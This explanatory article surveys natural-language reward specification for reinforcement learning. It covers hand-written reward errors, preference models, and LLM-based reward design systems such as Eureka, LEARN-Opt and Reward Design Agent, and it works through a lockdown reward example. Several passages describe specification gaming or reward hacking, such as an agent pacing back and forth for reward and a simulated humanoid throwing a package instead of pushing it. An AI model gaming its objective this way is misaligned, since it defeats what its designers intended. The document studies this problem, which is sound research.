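# Natural-language reward specification for reinforcement learning, and whether stakeholders can supply it

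## What is a reward function, and why write it in words?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from experience how to act. After each action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. It is the only information used in training about what people want from the agent, so a mistake in it teaches the agent the wrong behaviour.

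Today people usually program reward functions by hand. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if every new environment first needs a hand-programmed reward function. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) describe this work as still largely confined to experts. Natural-language reward specification is a proposed solution to both problems. A person describes in ordinary language what the agent should do, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, like those behind chatbots) turns the description into a reward function.

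### States, actions and returns

Picture a grid of cells with one cell marked as the goal, an example from the lecture slides of Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. The agent's state is the cell it stands on, and its actions are moves up, down, left and right. A trajectory is one run of behaviour, as a sequence of states and actions. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Suppose every move earns −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, so a run of six moves has a return of −6 and a run of four moves has a return of −4. Training that raises the average return therefore leads to short routes. (Many systems also use a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.)

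Now suppose that, to encourage the agent, the reward is +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. The return now counts moves towards the goal. An agent that walks straight to the goal in four moves earns 4, and the run ends. An agent that keeps stepping away and back earns +1 on every second move for as long as the run lasts, so the better policy under this reward is to never reach the goal.

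Most tasks involve several concerns at once. The usual approach is to measure each one, multiply it by a number that says how much it counts, and add up the results. The measured quantities are reward features and the numbers are weights. For a simulated walking body, a standard exercise in the field, the reward combines staying upright, moving forward and a charge for effort, as *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use a weightier example, a simulated pandemic in which the agent sets a lockdown stage from 0 (open) to 4 (strictest) at each of 192 steps. One of their two reward functions for this task is

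r = −10 × C − 0.1 × (s/4)^1.5 − 0.02 × |change in s|

where C is the fraction of the population in critical condition and s is the lockdown stage. Take two runs that each hold one stage throughout. The strict run stays at stage 2 with 0.1% of people critically ill, and its return over 192 steps is about −8.71. The loose run stays at stage 1 with 0.2% critically ill, and its return is −6.24. With these weights the agent should accept twice as many critical cases in exchange for one stage less of lockdown. Someone who read only the names of the three features could not have predicted that.

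### How comparisons yield a reward

A designer can type the weights in directly. Another route is to show people pairs of trajectories, ask which is better, and work back from these preference labels to the weights. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which links the returns of two trajectories, G₁ and G₂, to the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂))

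Equal returns give a probability of 0.5. In the pandemic example, the loose run's return is 2.47 higher, so the model gives a probability of about 0.92 that a person with these priorities would choose it. In the model, the other 8% represents noise in human judgement.

Learning uses the same formula to infer the unknown weights from the known labels. An algorithm starts with a guess, computes the probability of each label people gave, and adjusts the weights to make those labels as probable as possible. The result is a reward model, a reward function learned from data. Doubling every weight would leave the ranking of the two runs unchanged but raise the probability from 0.92 to 0.99. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how consistent the labels are, while the ratios between them reflect the person's priorities.

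The model assumes that people judge a trajectory by its summed reward, but there is evidence against this. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people instead respond to regret, which measures how far a stretch of behaviour departs from the best possible decisions. Two short clips can contain equal reward even though one leaves the agent next to the goal and the other leaves it in a dead end. In the paper's tests, the regret model predicted real human preferences better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that suited people better.

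### What experts do when they write rewards by hand

Designers usually write a reward function, train an agent, look at what it does and edit the numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

The same paper reports a test of how well this works. Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, had an hour each to train an agent for a small grid task called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner of the grid and water in another. The agent should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination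 of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The makers of the ten best agents earned a bonus. One simple correct answer was a reward of 1 when not hungry and 0 otherwise, which matches the task exactly, and any of the available algorithms could learn from it.

The researchers then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the real task as the best policy under the exact reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, 47% did, so 53% of the experts had written a reward that failed in at least one layout. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, because an agent standing at the water collects 0.3 on nearly every step without the risk of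 a long walk. This happens even though the values seem sensible as a ranking of how good each situation is.

Booth and colleagues trace most such failures to this habit of scoring each situation by itself. In their transcripts, 83% of the experts reasoned that way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate over a run. They also found overfitting, where a reward suits one learning algorithm and fails with others. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout. Fifteen of them had earlier dropped a reward that did far better with at least one standard algorithm. The test was narrow, since participants spent an hour on one toy grid, and seven of the thirty were undergraduates. But the task was much simpler than a real one, and participants were told exactly what counted as success, which a designer in the field often cannot know.

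Published work contains errors of the same kind. Knox reports a review of reward functions for self-driving cars that compared a car that drives well but crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. For example, if each stretch of progress earns +1 and a crash earns -1, a car that completes four stretches and then crashes gets +3, while the parked car gets 0. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the car that crashed the higher return.

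### Whose intent, and how it gets lost

The designer, the technical person who turns a wish into a reward function, is often not the person whose wishes matter. A stakeholder is anyone who has a say in what the agent should do or is affected by it, such as a patient whose insulin a pump controls or a health official who must defend a lockdown. Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned when it ranks possible outcomes, including gambles between outcomes, in the same order as the stakeholder does. This definition assumes that the stakeholder's stated ranking is sincere and accurate. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which proposes a way to measure alignment, warns that the measurement can mislead a designer when the ranking is insincere or inaccurate.

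A specification can miss the intent by including too little detail or too much. It is underspecified when several behaviours satisfy it equally well and not all of them are wanted. If two routes across the grid are equally short and one runs through a flowerbed, a reward of −1 per step does not favour either. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, use a stricter test, under which a specification is underspecified if more than one behaviour is optimal, even if the alternatives are harmless. A specification is overspecified when it pins down the behaviour with more detail than it needs, such as a reward for every cell of a chosen route when a reward at the goal would have been enough. Rani and colleagues stress that the two faults have very different consequences, since extra detail may rule out a good solution nobody had thought of, while missing detail can produce behaviour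 nobody expected.

Specification gaming, which many authors call reward hacking, is the best-known result. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that this included his food. The grid agent that steps back and forth for its +1 is a small case, and researchers have since measured the problem in far more capable systems.

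### What a text must convey

A description that replaces the hand-written formula has to specify everything the formula specifies. The reward functions for lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use as targets illustrate how much that is.

- Features: the text has to lead to quantities that the environment can measure. Shi and Knox start from a wish such as "drive safely", ask why it matters until they reach a more basic objective (fewer collisions), and then pick a measurable stand-in, such as peak acceleration.
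- Thresholds and curves: one of the insulin rewards starts to penalise low blood sugar at 70 mg/dL. In the lockdown reward the power of 1.5 makes stage 4 cost eight times as much as stage 1, where a straight line would make it four.
- Weights: in the lockdown reward, an extra 1% of the population in critical condition costs exactly as much per step as the strictest lockdown. "Health comes first" is compatible with that rate and with countless others.
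- Hard limits: the insulin rewards charge 10 trillion points for the patient's death, which no saving on other terms can offset. Compare a published driving reward that Knox quotes, with −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across a junction. Leaving aside its small charge per step, a crossing pays off on average whenever the chance of a crash is below one in eleven.
- Accumulation over time: the agent pays for a change of stage once, but pays for the stage itself at every step. Dropping from stage 1 to stage 0 and later going back costs 0.04 in changes and saves 0.0125 per step, so if infections stay the same it is worth doing for any gap of four steps or more. A stakeholder who asks for "stable policy" may have had months in mind.
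- Rare cases: the second lockdown reward adds a penalty for tightening the rules when infected, critically ill and dead people together make up less than 0.5% of the population. On every other step the two rewards are identical.

Rare cases are especially hard to cover in a text because the writer has to think of them first. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) points out that people choose a specification according to what they believe the machine can do, and those beliefs may be wrong. In the paper's example, if some switches work the opposite way from what the person believes, no reward the person would consider adequate will take the robot to the intended place. The paper proves that such cases exist even when the person reasons about the task without error.

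### From commands to language models

Researchers were using language in reinforcement learning well before large language models. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, divide the earlier work into tasks that involved language directly, such as following an instruction, and tasks in which text such as a manual or a wiki gave the agent background knowledge that helped it learn. Some projects trained a model to map commands to rewards, using commands paired with examples of the right behaviour. But the language models of the time were weak, and agents needed a great deal of training because they had to learn from experience both what the words referred to and how to act.

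Large language models already had much of that knowledge, and they could write code. In 2023 several groups, including the one that built a system called Eureka, used them to produce reward functions from descriptions. Cao and colleagues list "reward designer" as one of four roles that a language model can play in reinforcement learning. These systems usually test the proposed reward, observe the resulting behaviour and revise the code, so the process still relies on trial and error, but the model does part of the designer's work. The stakeholder's part is harder to delegate to a model. Rani and colleagues point out that a language model still has to translate what the user says into an objective, and they doubt that what users say contains enough information to do this.

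## How does a written description become a reward signal?

A language model can turn a written description into a reward in four ways. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) uses the instruction "Make the quadcopter reach and hover near a fixed position". Given this instruction, a model can read an account of a finished flight and judge whether the flight fits. It can write a program that computes a reward from the drone's distance to the position. If it also accepts images, it can score how well each camera picture matches the instruction. It can also compare two flights and pick the better one, and an algorithm can then fit a reward to many such choices.

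The instruction alone is rarely enough for any of these methods. Someone has to tell the model what the drone can measure, and often someone also has to write a test of success. A stakeholder could use a method on their own only if it needs no such input, or if an engineer can prepare that input in advance.

### Grading each run

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried the most direct method, which was to have GPT-3, an early large language model, supply the reward to agents learning simple games. In one, the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money. If the responder accepts, each player gets the agreed share, and otherwise neither gets anything. The agent plays the responder for a user with a particular sense of fairness, such as one who would refuse any offer below 30% of the money.

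After a round, a program assembles a prompt from four pieces of text: a description of the game, the user's wishes, an account of what happened, and a question asking whether the outcome satisfies the user. If the user's minimum is 30% and the agent accepted $20 out of $100, the model should answer "No". A second program converts "No" to a reward of 0 and "Yes" to a reward of 1, and training continues.

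The researchers acted as the users, and their prompts never stated the minimum. They gave GPT-3 either ten labelled offers or one labelled offer with a short explanation. With ten examples, GPT-3 did about as well as an ordinary classifier trained on the same offers. With one example and an explanation, it stayed accurate while the classifier did not. Removing the explanation cut GPT-3's accuracy by about 32% on average, so the explanation carried information that the example lacked. In other games, the user wanted a familiar kind of outcome, such as equal payoffs, and the prompt contained a definition but no examples. However, the researchers had first tuned the prompt's wording on one game to get accurate answers.

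In a pilot study, ten people rated an agent trained on their own objective as much better aligned than an agent trained on a different one. This is a weak test, because an agent could pass it and still miss much of what a person wants.

For each task, a programmer has to write code that turns a run into text, and this code limits what the model can grade. If the account of a negotiation gives only the final deal, the model cannot judge whether the agent was rude along the way. When the run is itself a text, such as a chatbot's answer, the description often takes the form of a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. Grading runs throughout training also takes many queries to the model, as Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*. Kwon and colleagues kept this manageable in their smallest games by querying GPT-3 in batches and reusing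 the saved answers.

### Writing the reward function as code

If the model writes the reward function as a program, a computer can run that program millions of times without consulting the model again. Yu and colleagues split the writing into two stages. In the first, GPT-4 fills in a template that describes a robot's movements, with blanks for choices and numbers. In the second, it translates the completed description into code that sets targets and weights for ready-made reward terms. The reward has the form

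R = −(w₁ × n₁(r₁) + w₂ × n₂(r₂) + …)

where each r is the gap between a measured quantity and its target, n converts the gap into a cost that is never negative, and w is the weight. Suppose the target for body height is 0.6 m with a weight of 5. A robot standing at 0.4 m then gets −1 from this term, if the cost is simply the size of the gap.

A planner replaces reinforcement learning. It searches for the movements with the highest reward and replans at every control step, so a user can watch the result immediately and ask for changes. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot hand, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the model combined ready-made skills. The researchers had written the template, the reward terms, the coding rules and an example of the expected output, and a user can ask only for what the reward terms can express.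 Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to compare it with their own system, *Text2Reward*, and could apply it effectively to only two tasks in one of their test suites. The method struggled with objects such as an office chair, whose shape a single point cannot represent.

In Text2Reward, GPT-4 writes the reward as code, in whatever form suits the task, instead of using fixed terms. It receives the instruction, an expert's summary of the environment written as Python classes, and a set of mathematical functions. Some runs also include a worked example, which pairs an instruction for another task with a reward function known to work for it. Running the code and returning any error messages to GPT-4 cut the error rate from 10% to almost zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the trained policies did as well as or better than policies trained on rewards that experts had tuned.

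Xie and colleagues also used human feedback to revise the reward function when an instruction was ambiguous. When they asked a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, it lay the wrong way up. After watching the video, the user wrote "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up", and the next reward function corrected this. In a block-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% when the first draft of the reward function had drawn on a worked example. The gain was smaller without the example. The person giving feedback saw only the video and a learning curve, so a stakeholder could in principle give it, although in these experiments the researchers did so themselves.

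### Eureka's search

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) automated the revisions. Their system, *Eureka*, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the parts of the simulator's source code that define what the agent can observe and do. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each one that runs.
3. A success measure written by an expert scores every policy, and the system keeps the reward function behind the best one.
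4. GPT-4 receives that function, its score and a record of how each reward term changed during training, and writes 16 variations.
5. The search stops after five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so they tried up to 400 reward functions for each.

One of their printed examples is for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. An early version added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, which paid the hand for staying away. A later version replaced this with a term that is largest when a finger reaches the object. The same later version also includes a "penalty" for spinning the object too fast:

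0.2 × e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) whenever the speed is above 0.5

This penalty is 0.2 just above the threshold but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so the faster spin is almost unpenalized. The search keeps any reward that leads to a high success score, even if its terms don't do what their names suggest. Several of these projects present readable code as an advantage over rewards learned by a neural network, but a stakeholder who relied on the term names here would misunderstand the reward.

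Eureka beat the experts' reward functions on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a scale normalised to the experts' results. The result is more impressive because the training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards. But the comparison used the same measure that had guided Eureka's search. For 20 of the tasks, this measure was a plain test of success or failure.

The headline number also makes the result look broader than it is. Ma and colleagues assume that a ground-truth reward already exists and is merely hard to learn from, for instance because it is given only at the end of an episode. Eureka then finds a reward that is easier to learn from. Someone must therefore already be able to write code that measures how good any given policy is, which is most of the difficulty for a stakeholder.

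The code and the description may also disagree, a risk that Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raise in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*. A user writes "make humanoids stand up", while an expert defines success as a torso above a certain height, and the two may want different things. They have a separate language model compare the description with the code and rewrite both to agree. It expands the user's sentence into a fixed template covering the objects, their goal states, the starting conditions and what should happen after the goal. If a task has no success code, the model writes some by imitating the code for another task in the same environment. This makes the search more consistent, but the procedure does not include asking the user whether the rewritten description is still what they meant.

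### Dropping the hand-written success measure

LEARN-Opt, built by Cardenoso and Caarls, generates the success measure as well as the reward functions. It receives a description of the system to be controlled and an objective, both in ordinary language, and no source code. One prompt extracts a list of the quantities that the agent observes and controls, and another produces candidate reward functions. LEARN-Opt trains a policy on each candidate and records the policy's behavior. Meanwhile, a model proposes a numerical measure of good performance and writes code to compute it and rank the candidates. LEARN-Opt generates three of these evaluators independently, and they choose the best reward function by majority vote. As in Eureka, the winner is the starting point for the next round, and LEARN-Opt runs five rounds in total.

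Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model. They then retrained on each final reward function with four new random seeds. The table compares the best and the average of the ten runs with the simulator's built-in reward function.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, best / average | LEARN-Opt, best / average |
|---|---|---|---|
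| Balancing a pole: squared angle error, in thousandths (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 / 5.02 | 3.40 / 5.59 |
| Drone: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.75 |
| Four-legged robot: forward speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 7.82 / 5.55 | 8.07 / 5.30 |
| Humanoid: forward speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 5.90 / 3.99 | 5.42 / 4.46 |
| Robot arm: share of steps with the cabinet open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.15 |

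The best LEARN-Opt run beat the original reward on four of the five tasks, although some of the differences are within the noise. The average run was worse than the original on all five, as was Eureka's average run. Someone who ran either system once would probably have done better with the original reward.

Running it ten times and keeping the best solves this only if there is a way to recognise the best. Cardenoso and Caarls used hand-written measures for that, so LEARN-Opt still needed human input for the final choice, though not during the search. A stakeholder might be able to choose by watching ten videos, but the paper does not test this. Replacing the model's own measures with hand-written ones during the search also raised the four-legged robot's average speed from 5.30 to 7.01 and reduced the drone's average distance from its target from 0.75 to 0.46, but it made the average on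 pole balancing worse.

LEARN-Opt also relied partly on the source code, because the researchers wrote the system descriptions by adapting the documentation of similar environments and adding information from the code. The description of the drone lists 12 observations by number, including three components of "projected gravity". An engineer could write this description once and let other people supply objectives, but a stakeholder could hardly write it.

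### Reaching the goal and ignoring the instruction

A success measure usually checks the end state, while instructions often also specify how to reach it. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. In one task, a humanoid robot has to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. The success test checks only whether the package is within 0.1 m of the target, and with Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package there instead of pushing it.

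Reward Design Agent changes the search to select reward functions by subtask grades. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, divides the instruction into subtasks (seven for the package task) and writes reward functions with a term for each. After training, the model uses images from three runs of every policy, together with the reward values, to grade each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and give a reason. The system keeps the reward function with the highest average grade and revises it. It can also rewrite one subtask per round.

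In one round of the package task, the robot was pushing the box with its torso. The model graded the subtask "Place both hands on the rear face of the box" 0.5. It then changed the subtask to require continuous contact with both palms, and multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. A robot scoring 0.8 with one hand and 0.1 with the other would keep a tenth of that reward.

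Images also helped with ordinary training failures. A robot arm that was supposed to plug in a charger held it in front of the socket until time ran out. The reward for being close had levelled off, so pushing further earned almost nothing until the charger was fully in. The model identified this problem from the images and reward values, and proposed rewarding gentle contact with the opening.

Lee and colleagues ran tests on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench. They gave Eureka the same model (GPT-5), instructions and computing budget. GPT-4.1 rated videos of the trained policies from 1 to 5 on how well the policies followed the instruction. The researchers rescaled these ratings to an alignment score with a maximum of 1.

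| Reward function | ManiSkill: alignment / success | HumanoidBench: alignment / success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-written, from the benchmark | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.47 / slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.42 |

Reward Design Agent and Eureka performed similarly on the tabletop tasks. On the longer humanoid tasks, Eureka succeeded slightly more often but followed the instructions much less closely. On the package task, Reward Design Agent was already delivering the package every time early in the search, but its alignment score was only 0.30. Later rounds raised the score to 0.68, while Eureka's was 0.28. In a separate test on the charger and package tasks, adding the visual analysis to a Eureka-style search raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Dividing the instruction into subtasks added little to alignment but raised the success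 rate from 0.83 to 1.

The evidence that Eureka ignores instructions therefore comes mainly from four tasks, and no people rated the behaviour. Reward Design Agent also had an advantage similar to the one Eureka had in its own evaluation, because one vision-language model's grades guided its search and another's ratings decided the comparison. Lee and colleagues chose a different model as judge to reduce this bias, though both came from OpenAI. They also describe dividing each rating of 1 to 5 by 5, which cannot give a score below 0.2, yet they report 0.08 for the expert reward on the package task. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the exact values. The thrown package is visible on video, so that observation does not depend on a rating.

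The search takes 20 to 40 hours of GPU time for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid task. It also still relies on experts. The model receives the environment's code, including the success condition, and the researchers wrote the humanoid instructions. When the model rewrites a subtask, it has to infer what the instruction's author would have wanted. Requiring both palms on the box was a reasonable inference, since the full instruction mentions both hands, but nobody confirmed it.

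### Scoring images against the text

A vision-language model can also produce the reward directly. VLM-RM, which Rocamonde and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a model called CLIP that was trained to match images with captions. As Cardenoso and Caarls describe the method, CLIP turns the current camera image into one list of numbers and the written goal into another. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

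reward = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If the image and text were encoded as the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the reward would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real lists have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same. The reward rises as the scene looks more like the description.

This method needs only a sentence and a camera, with no source code or success measure, so in principle it is the most accessible to stakeholders. But a single similarity score gives little information about what went wrong. Lee and colleagues argue that such scores merge different failures and miss the step-by-step information that fine control requires. A picture of a package at its target looks the same whether the robot pushed it there or threw it.

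Newer systems use the model's knowledge more fully. Some show a vision-language model a run and ask how far the task has progressed. Others train the model further on robot data, as Zhai and colleagues did in 2025 for robots learning in the real world, and as the RoboReward project did in 2026 to produce general-purpose reward models for robotics. Lee and colleagues object that these approaches need curated data, that a learned reward is hard to correct once a policy misbehaves, and that large models are slow to run alongside a fast simulator. In their experiments, training one humanoid policy took 10 million steps, each of which needed a reward. Reward Design Agent computed these rewards with code and ran its vision-language model on only three recorded runs per policy.

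Lee and colleagues were promoting an alternative, and their objections are strongest in simulation, where code can read the exact position of every object. A robot in a kitchen has to estimate positions from camera images, so a reward that works from images is more useful there.

### Labelling pairs of runs

The remaining method fits a reward to preference labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, but a language model or vision-language model, instead of a person, labels which of two trajectories better fits the description. LLM4PG, as Cardenoso and Caarls describe it, first translates the numbers recorded in each trajectory into prose so that a language model can compare the two. RL-VLM-F skips the translation by showing a vision-language model two images and the written goal. EARS, a more recent method, also has a language model label pairs.

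A small example shows what such labels can and cannot establish. Suppose the description asks a drone to stay near a point and fly smoothly, and the reward is −(a × distance + b × jerkiness) with unknown weights a and b. Flight 1 has an average distance of 0.2 and a jerkiness of 3, and flight 2 has 0.3 and 1. If the model prefers flight 2, then

0.3a + b < 0.2a + 3b, so a < 20b

Next it compares flight 3 (distance 0.2, jerkiness 2) with flight 4 (0.6 and 1) and prefers flight 3. That gives 0.2a + 2b < 0.6a + b, so a > 2.5b. Two labels have narrowed the ratio of the weights to between 2.5 and 20, and further pairs would narrow it more. (With noisy labels, the formula makes ratios outside this range improbable instead of ruling them out.)

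So this procedure can produce precise weights from a description that contains none. But "stay near the point and fly smoothly" does not specify which of these flights is better, so the model has to choose based on its general knowledge or the wording of the prompt, and the fitted weights reflect that choice. If the stakeholder would have chosen differently, more labels from the same model will make the estimated ratio more precise without correcting it.

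Labelling reduces the number of queries because the fitted reward model replaces them once there are enough labels. Beyond the queries, someone only has to provide runs that differ in ways that matter and a way to present them to the labelling model.

### What people supplied besides the instruction

| Method | What the model received besides the instruction | What separated good runs from bad |
|---|---|---|
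| Kwon and colleagues | Game description, examples or definitions, and an account of each run from hand-written code | The model's yes or no |
| Yu and colleagues | Movement template, reward terms, coding rules and an example output | A user watching the robot |
| Xie and colleagues | Expert's summary of the environment, helper functions, sometimes a worked example | A user's comments on video |
| Eureka (Ma and colleagues) | Simulator source code | An expert's success measure |
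| LEARN-Opt (Cardenoso and Caarls) | System description written partly from source code | The model's own measures, then the researchers' measures to pick the best of ten runs |
| Reward Design Agent (Lee and colleagues) | Environment code with the success condition, and an image | The model's grades for images of the runs |
| VLM-RM | Camera images | Similarity between image and text |
| LLM4PG | Runs translated into prose | The model's choice within each pair |

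Some of these inputs are smaller obstacles because an expert has to supply them only once. After an engineer describes a robot's sensors, many people can write instructions for it, and the same is true of the movement template of Yu and colleagues and the Python classes of Xie and colleagues. But every new goal needs a new success measure, so a stakeholder who depends on Eureka has to go back to an expert each time. LEARN-Opt and Reward Design Agent are therefore important steps, though neither removes the need for an expert completely. They use a language model instead of hand-written code to judge success, so the quality of the judgement depends on how well the model understands the instruction.

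The instructions also came from experts. Eureka used the benchmarks' official task descriptions where it could, LEARN-Opt reused Eureka's objectives, and Lee and colleagues wrote their humanoid instructions from the official task definitions. Their full instruction for the package task was to place both hands behind the box, stay balanced and regulate force so that the box moves smoothly. The researchers knew the simulator, the success condition and how such robots tend to fail, whereas a warehouse manager would more likely have written "take the package over there".

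## What does a full description contain that a stakeholder's would lack?

For each of their six reward functions, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prepared a "privileged" reward description, written by someone who had seen the function, and a "realistic" one, which imitates a stakeholder's. The reward function is the experiment's ground truth. It represents what the stakeholder really wants, and the method under test is not given it. Comparing the two descriptions with the function shows what a stakeholder would probably leave out, and what is lost in putting the function into words even when the writer can see it.

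### Who wrote the two texts

Language models wrote both the privileged and the realistic text. For the privileged text, a model received the reward function's code and described it in ordinary language, including how the terms trade off against each other. For the realistic text, a model received a summary of the reward function and filled in a template with headings for the outcomes to avoid and the trade-offs between objectives. The researchers hypothesize that a careful person could have written the realistic text, but no health official or patient took part.

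The summary gave the realistic writer an advantage that a stakeholder would not have. The realistic texts for both lockdown rewards list three aims: few critical cases, light restrictions and a stable policy. One of the rewards also penalises tightening the rules while infections are low, and only its text includes a warning against this. An official with an empty template might have forgotten this point, or added others that the formula does not cover. The realistic text therefore probably covers the right concerns better than a stakeholder's would, and the comparison mainly tests whether it conveys how much each concern counts.

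### The lockdown reward, term by term

The reward with the extra penalty is

r = −10 × C − 10 × T × (min(ρ − 0.005, 0) / 0.005)² − 0.1 × (s/4)^1.5 − 0.02 × |change in s|

C and s are the critically ill fraction and the lockdown stage, as before. T is 1 on a step when the agent raises the stage and 0 otherwise. ρ is the fraction of people who were infected, critically ill or dead at the previous step. If ρ is at least 0.5%, the second term is zero. If ρ is zero, the squared part equals 1 and raising the stage lowers the reward by 10 points. Each of the 192 steps is one day.

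| Part of the formula | Privileged text | Realistic text |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cases, weight 10 | Weight kept | "As low as possible", no weight |
| Lockdown stage, weight 0.1 | Weight kept | Low stages preferred, no weight |
| Exponent of 1.5 on the stage | Missing | Missing |
| Change of stage, weight 0.02 | Weight kept | Long stretches of one stage, no weight |
| Tightening early, weight 10 | Weight kept, scale missing | Strong reluctance, no weight |
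| Threshold of 0.5% | "Negligible or very low" | "Actually low" |
| Square | Missing | Missing |
| Infected, critically ill and dead counted together | "Infection rate" | "Current number of infections" |

The weights in the privileged text are correct. It equates an extra 0.01 of the population in critical condition with the strictest lockdown stage, and the formula's penalty for each is 0.1. The text sets the penalty for a one-stage change at 0.2 times that amount, which matches the formula's 0.02. These rates are the main thing the realistic text lacks.

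But the privileged text is still incomplete, and the missing parts can change which policy is better. It omits the exponent, so a reader would most naturally assume that the penalty for a stage rises linearly. Suppose that stage 4 would hold critical cases at 0.3% and stage 3 would let them reach 0.6%. Under the formula, the total daily penalty is 0.130 for stage 4 and 0.125 for stage 3, so stage 3 is slightly better. With a linear penalty, the total for stage 3 rises to 0.135, so stage 4 is better. A linear penalty also doubles the penalty for stage 1, which makes staying fully open better in some cases where light restrictions are better under the formula.

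The weight on early tightening is almost unusable. The privileged text equates one unit of a "political penalty factor" with one unit of the proportion of critical cases, which would mean the whole population in critical condition for a day. It does not explain that the factor runs from 0 to 1. A reader who took the factor to be the plain shortfall below 0.5% would never penalize tightening by more than 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, when the true maximum is 200 times as large. Omitting the square matters less. With 0.25% of people infected, the penalty for raising the stage is 2.5 points, and it would be 5 without the square.

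Because ρ counts the dead, and the number of deaths never falls, the penalty disappears for the rest of the run once 0.5% of the population has died, even if nobody is still infected. An official would be unlikely to ask for this, and it may be an accident of the code. A complete description would still have to include it, because the experiment treats the code as the true intent.

A description that included all of these details would restate the formula in words, and only someone who already had the formula could write it.

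### What a text without numbers leaves open

In the realistic text, public health is critical, but the agent should "carefully balance" it against the economic and social cost of lockdowns. Take two policies that each hold one stage, so that nothing changes from day to day:

| | Stage 2, 0.2% critically ill | Stage 1, 0.4% critically ill |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of critical cases | 10 × 0.002 = 0.0200 | 10 × 0.004 = 0.0400 |
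| Cost of the stage | 0.1 × 0.5^1.5 = 0.0354 | 0.1 × 0.25^1.5 = 0.0125 |
| Total per day | 0.0554 | 0.0525 |
| Total with the health weight doubled | 0.0754 | 0.0925 |

As in the earlier example, stage 1 is better under the formula, which gives critical cases a weight of 10. With a weight of 20, stage 2 is better. The ranking changes at a weight of about 11.4, so a reader whose guess was 15% too high would rank the stages wrongly. The realistic text gives no reason to choose 10 over 20, since both are careful balances.

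The gap is larger for early tightening. The realistic text tells the agent to "be very hesitant" to add restrictions when infections are low, and describes the burden on the public as feeling much heavier at such times. The formula subtracts 10 points for raising the stage by one at zero infections, and 0.1 for a day of the strictest lockdown. One early tightening is therefore as bad as 100 days of the strictest lockdown, more than half of the entire run, and 500 times as bad as an ordinary change of stage. Few people would take "very hesitant" to mean a penalty that large, and an official who learned of it might well reject it.

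The text's emphasis can also mislead. Policy consistency appears under all three headings of the template, and the agent should put it ahead of "immediate reaction". But in the formula it carries the smallest penalty of any concern, and the benefit of relaxing for a few days can outweigh the penalty for the two stage changes involved. A reader who followed the text would keep the stage fixed for much longer.

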